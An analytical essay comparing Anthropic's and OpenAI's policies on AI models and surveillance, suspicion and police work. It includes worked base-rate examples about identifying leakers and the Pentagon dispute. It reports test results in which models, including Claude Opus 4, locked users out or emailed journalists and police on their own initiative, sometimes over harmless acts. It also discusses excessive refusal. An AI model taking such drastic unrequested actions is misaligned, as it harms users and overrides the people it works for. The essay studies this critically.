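OpenAI relies more on ranked instructions. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks its own fixed rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. It lists mass surveillance among the severe harms its models should never facilitate. Models must take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email, and should do nothing if two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. A section on privacy warns that a model with web access could combine harmless facts about a private person into a revealing profile.

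OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new one is organised around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Requests about suspicious people are often difficult because the requester may have a good reason for asking and still be wrong about the suspect.

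Both companies discourage their models from acting on a suspicion without being asked. Anthropic wants Claude to take responsibility for not causing harm itself, but wants strict limits on Claude intervening to prevent harm that nobody asked it to address. For now, it tells Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society hasn't set up ways to handle such reports. Claude can still raise its concerns with the user or decline to continue. OpenAI's 2025 rules similarly prohibit its models from adopting law enforcement as a goal of their own, and give whistleblowing as an example.

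These limits concern who takes the initiative. They apply as much to a fraud that ended last year as to one that could still be prevented, so they aren't a bias against prevention. OpenAI still lets its employees refer users to the police, and Anthropic reports child abuse material to the authorities, as well as cases in which a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse.

### When models contacted the authorities

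Anthropic had seen what a model might do without such limits. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described tests in which the model found evidence of very serious wrongdoing by its users. When testers let it run commands on a computer and told it something like "take initiative", it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

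Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, gave the example of a company marketing a drug on the basis of faked data. The company had already faked the data, but the patients who would take the drug had not yet been harmed, so a report would have served both investigation and prevention. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* quotes two somewhat inconsistent explanations from Bowman: that the prompts that produced the reporting behaviour were "unusual but not super exotic", and that they were "very unusual" and the behaviour could not happen in normal use.

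Other companies' models did similar things. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test others in invented situations, and used it to test 14 models. Some of them tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be responding more to the familiar pattern of a corporate crime story than to actual harm.

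Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, gave models ordinary office tasks and left evidence of misconduct in the files. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complicated or the model had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. A model's decision to report therefore depends partly on factors unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

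Even a model that responded only to evidence would make many false reports if serious fraud were rare. Suppose companies use a model for ten million office tasks, 100 of which involve a serious fraud. The model reports 90 of the frauds and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the other tasks. It would send the authorities 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% would be correct. Anthropic's ban on unauthorised reporting makes sense at that error rate, but it also means Claude would not report the 90 real frauds to the authorities, even if the user ignored its concerns.

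### What customers may ask for

Anthropic published an updated usage policy on 8 October 2026, partly in response to misuse it had seen over the previous year, and the policy took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions surveillance as one kind of misuse. The policy bans customers from using Claude to track people without their consent through their location, communications or associations, whether live or by analysing data collected earlier. It gives predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations as examples in the same sentence. Another rule bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, including whom to investigate, arrest or release.

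OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" personal traits or profiling. The ban closely follows the EU's AI Act but also applies outside the EU. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists the Act's banned practices for customers.

| Use | Anthropic's general policy | OpenAI's policy |
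|---|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Banned for the police | Banned if based solely on traits or profiling |
| Helping police investigate a past crime | Legal research allowed; suggesting whom to investigate or tracking people without consent banned | Allowed if OpenAI approves |
| Recognising faces | Banned for tracking people without consent, live or in recordings | Live identification in public banned; databases need the consent of the people in them |
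| Deciding whether to discipline a worker | A qualified person must review the advice, and the worker must be told about the AI | A human must review automated high-stakes actions |

OpenAI's rule has no counterpart for past crimes, so it doesn't cover using nationality and debt to guess who committed last night's burglary. But OpenAI also bans classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which probably covers that case. The word "solely" in OpenAI's rule leaves the same loophole as in the EU's ban.

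OpenAI's separate principles for national security work, which also cover policing, prohibit mass domestic surveillance and automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest, but they do not prohibit investigations in general. OpenAI does not base its limits on whether an operation is offensive or defensive, because the same operation can often be described either way. Prevention and investigation can overlap in the same way. The FBI's search for Khalid al-Mihdhar in August 2001, for example, could have served both purposes.

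Anthropic's stricter rules could hinder useful checks. Angela Lipps's lawyer could have used Claude to check her bank records for where she was during the thefts, because Lipps would have consented. A detective who did the same without her consent would apparently break the policy, even though the check would have cleared her. Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate, but an ordinary police department can't assume it will get such terms.

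### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's limits had annoyed American officials well before 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, summarising a report by Semafor, describes law enforcement agencies that felt constrained by the company's refusal to allow surveillance. The dispute became much more serious on 27 February 2026, when, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

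Two courts have disagreed about parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by 2 to 1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic requested a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

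The government can reasonably object that voters didn't choose Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. But a supplier can reasonably refuse to help search millions of people, particularly when the law was written before software could read all their messages. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance depends on how many people the government searches, and it would apply whether the government wanted to prevent an attack or investigate one. The limit is also fragile, because a government that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another.

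### Two requests about a leak

A model can apply the general factors to an employer's requests without a separate rule for past and future harm. Suppose a company gives a model all the work messages of its 5,000 employees and asks who is likely to leak documents in the coming year. If five employees will leak, and the model flags 80% of them and 2% of everyone else, it will name four leakers and about 100 people who won't leak, so about 4% of its flags will be correct.

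The people flagged as possible leakers may have complained about their managers or mentioned a friend who is a journalist. These are weak reasons for suspicion, and they are better evidence of what someone is like than of any plan to leak. Nobody on the list can prove that they won't leak anything, and a manager who has seen the list may quietly stop promoting them. A model should refuse to name anyone, but it could help the company work out which documents too many people can open.

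Now suppose a confidential document has already leaked, and the company gives the model the access logs and asks who sent it. Only 12 people opened the document, including the leaker. A leaker would copy the file to a personal drive 60% of the time, while an innocent colleague would do so 5% of the time, perhaps to work at home. Across many such leaks, an average of 0.6 leakers and 0.55 of the 11 innocent people would copy the file, so about 52% of the people who copied it would be leakers.

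The second request involves far fewer people and a record of something they did. A suspect can also explain that record, for example by showing that a manager asked for the copy. A model can therefore help the company list who copied the file and draft neutral questions for them. It should not recommend dismissing anyone, since nearly half of such suspects would be innocent. The leaker might also not be in the logs, because someone could have photographed a colleague's screen. If there is a 70% chance that the leaker is one of the 12, the chance that such a suspect is guilty falls to about 43%.

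Changing the facts reverses both answers. In the first case, suppose an employee has told a colleague that she will send the customer database to a competitor on Friday, and the colleague has reported it. If one in five people who make such a specific threat carry it out, there is a 20% chance that she will. That is lower than the probability in the access-log case, but the company can still prevent the leak. A model should help the company restrict her access to the database for a few days and arrange a conversation with her. Both steps are mild, and the company can restore her access if she was joking.

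In the second case, suppose the logs are missing and the company instead gives the model the private messages of all 5,000 people, one of whom is the leaker. With the same error rates as the forecast, the model would flag the leaker 80% of the time, along with about 100 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, even lower than in the original forecast, and it would have read everyone's private messages to produce them.

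| Request | People searched | Chance that suspicion is correct | What a model could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will leak? (all work messages) | 5,000 | 4% | Decline to name people; help protect documents |
| Who leaked? (access logs) | 12 | 52% | List who copied the file; draft questions |
| Will she carry out her threat? | 1 | 20% | Help restrict access briefly and plan a conversation |
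| Who leaked? (all private messages) | 5,000 | 0.8% | Decline the search; suggest narrower checks |

Anthropic's policy would treat these requests in roughly the same way, but it leaves some doubt about the access logs. The main policy requires a person's consent for tracking, but *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bans monitoring people's online activities without "notification or consent", which suggests that telling them might be enough. Many employers tell staff that they log access to files, but fewer obtain consent that an employee could freely refuse. The rule that workers must be told about AI's role in a disciplinary decision helps them ask what data the software used. But Anthropic exempts internal research that isn't the final recommendation, so an employer might argue that the rule doesn't cover a list of suspects.

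A leak may also reveal something the public needs to know. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about someone the bank had hired. An AI assistant that helped with every narrow, well-evidenced search for a past leaker would sometimes help an employer punish someone for reporting wrongdoing. Assistants should therefore find out what a document revealed before helping to identify who leaked it.

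### How well models judge people

The error rates in these examples are invented, and real ones may be much worse. Predicting crime is difficult even with good records. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid gave online volunteers short descriptions of 1,000 Florida defendants and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. The volunteers' combined judgements were right 67% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use, was right about 65% of the time. A simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. A language model that reads the same file may write a more persuasive explanation, but the file doesn't contain much more information than those two facts about what the person will do.

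Language models can also treat the way someone writes as evidence. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues asked models to decide hypothetical criminal cases in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant that had no bearing on the crime. On average, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English. In a second test, they sentenced 27.7% of the first group to death for murder, compared with 22.8% of the second.

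Companies have since replaced the models in that study, and newer ones might do better. But the finding applies directly to the employer's first request, because a model that looks for future leakers in staff messages has little to go on except how people write, so it could flag people for their dialect. In the access-log case, the employer can reduce this risk by giving the model only the logs.

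Overconfidence makes such errors more dangerous. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that language models mostly rated their confidence in their answers between 80% and 100%, even though they were wrong far more often than that implies. The questions had known answers, so the results don't show how confident a model would be about a person's future. But suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that an employee will leak, and the real chance is 20%. An employer whose threshold for suspension is 50% would suspend the employee by mistake, and would have no leak to compare with the forecast afterwards.

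### What a model can't see

A better model would still have only the information the requester gave it. An employer might supply the access logs but not the holiday calendar, which would show that one suspect was away and that somebody else had used the account. A detective could phone the suspect or visit the office. A model in a chat window can request the calendar from the employer, but it has no way to check whether the employer left something out on purpose.

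The model can't verify the requester's purpose either. A message that seems to come from a security manager might come from a jealous colleague who has copied the logs. Some harmful requests look exactly like legitimate ones, and asking for a reason only filters out people unwilling to lie. A model can more safely give help that would do little damage if misused, such as explaining how to preserve evidence or run a fair interview.

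Anthropic's constitution also notes that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a manager wrongly takes one alarming joke in ten seriously. If a second manager makes mistakes equally often but independently, both will be wrong about only one joke in 100. Asking the same model twice gives much less protection, because it will probably misread the same joke both times. If thousands of employers use that model, people who make that kind of joke will come under suspicion at all of them. Any second opinion should therefore come from a person or a different system, preferably one with evidence the first model did not have.

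### The cost of refusing

Even with these limits, refusing to help prevent violence can lead to deaths. Anthropic warns in general terms in its constitution that excessive caution has real downsides. Suppose school staff ask a model for help with 10,000 threatening messages from pupils, 50 of which come from pupils who are planning an attack. Without help, the staff would recognise 30 of the 50. With help, they would recognise 40 but have 500 more needless conversations with pupils. If a needless conversation does 1 unit of harm and recognising a planned attack does 1,000 units of good, refusing would avoid 500 units of harm and give up 10,000 units of good.

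The case for helping is strong because the school already has the messages, each pupil has written something specific, and the first response is a conversation. It would be much weaker if the school wanted to search every pupil's private accounts or expel everyone the model flagged. A good answer would discuss what makes a threat more or less serious, suggest innocent explanations, and urge the staff to call the police if there is a weapon or a date.

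OpenAI has another reason to limit how freely a model can refuse. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to follow based on their own view of what is good for society. A model that refused all preventive work because it distrusted the police would impose a political opinion on all its users, as would a model that reported every suspicious user.

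If an assistant refuses to list future leakers, the employer can download another model and run it without any company enforcing a usage policy. That model might produce the 104 names without a warning that 100 of them are probably wrong. An assistant that declines to name anyone, but explains the arithmetic and offers to help protect the documents, is more likely to change the employer's mind.
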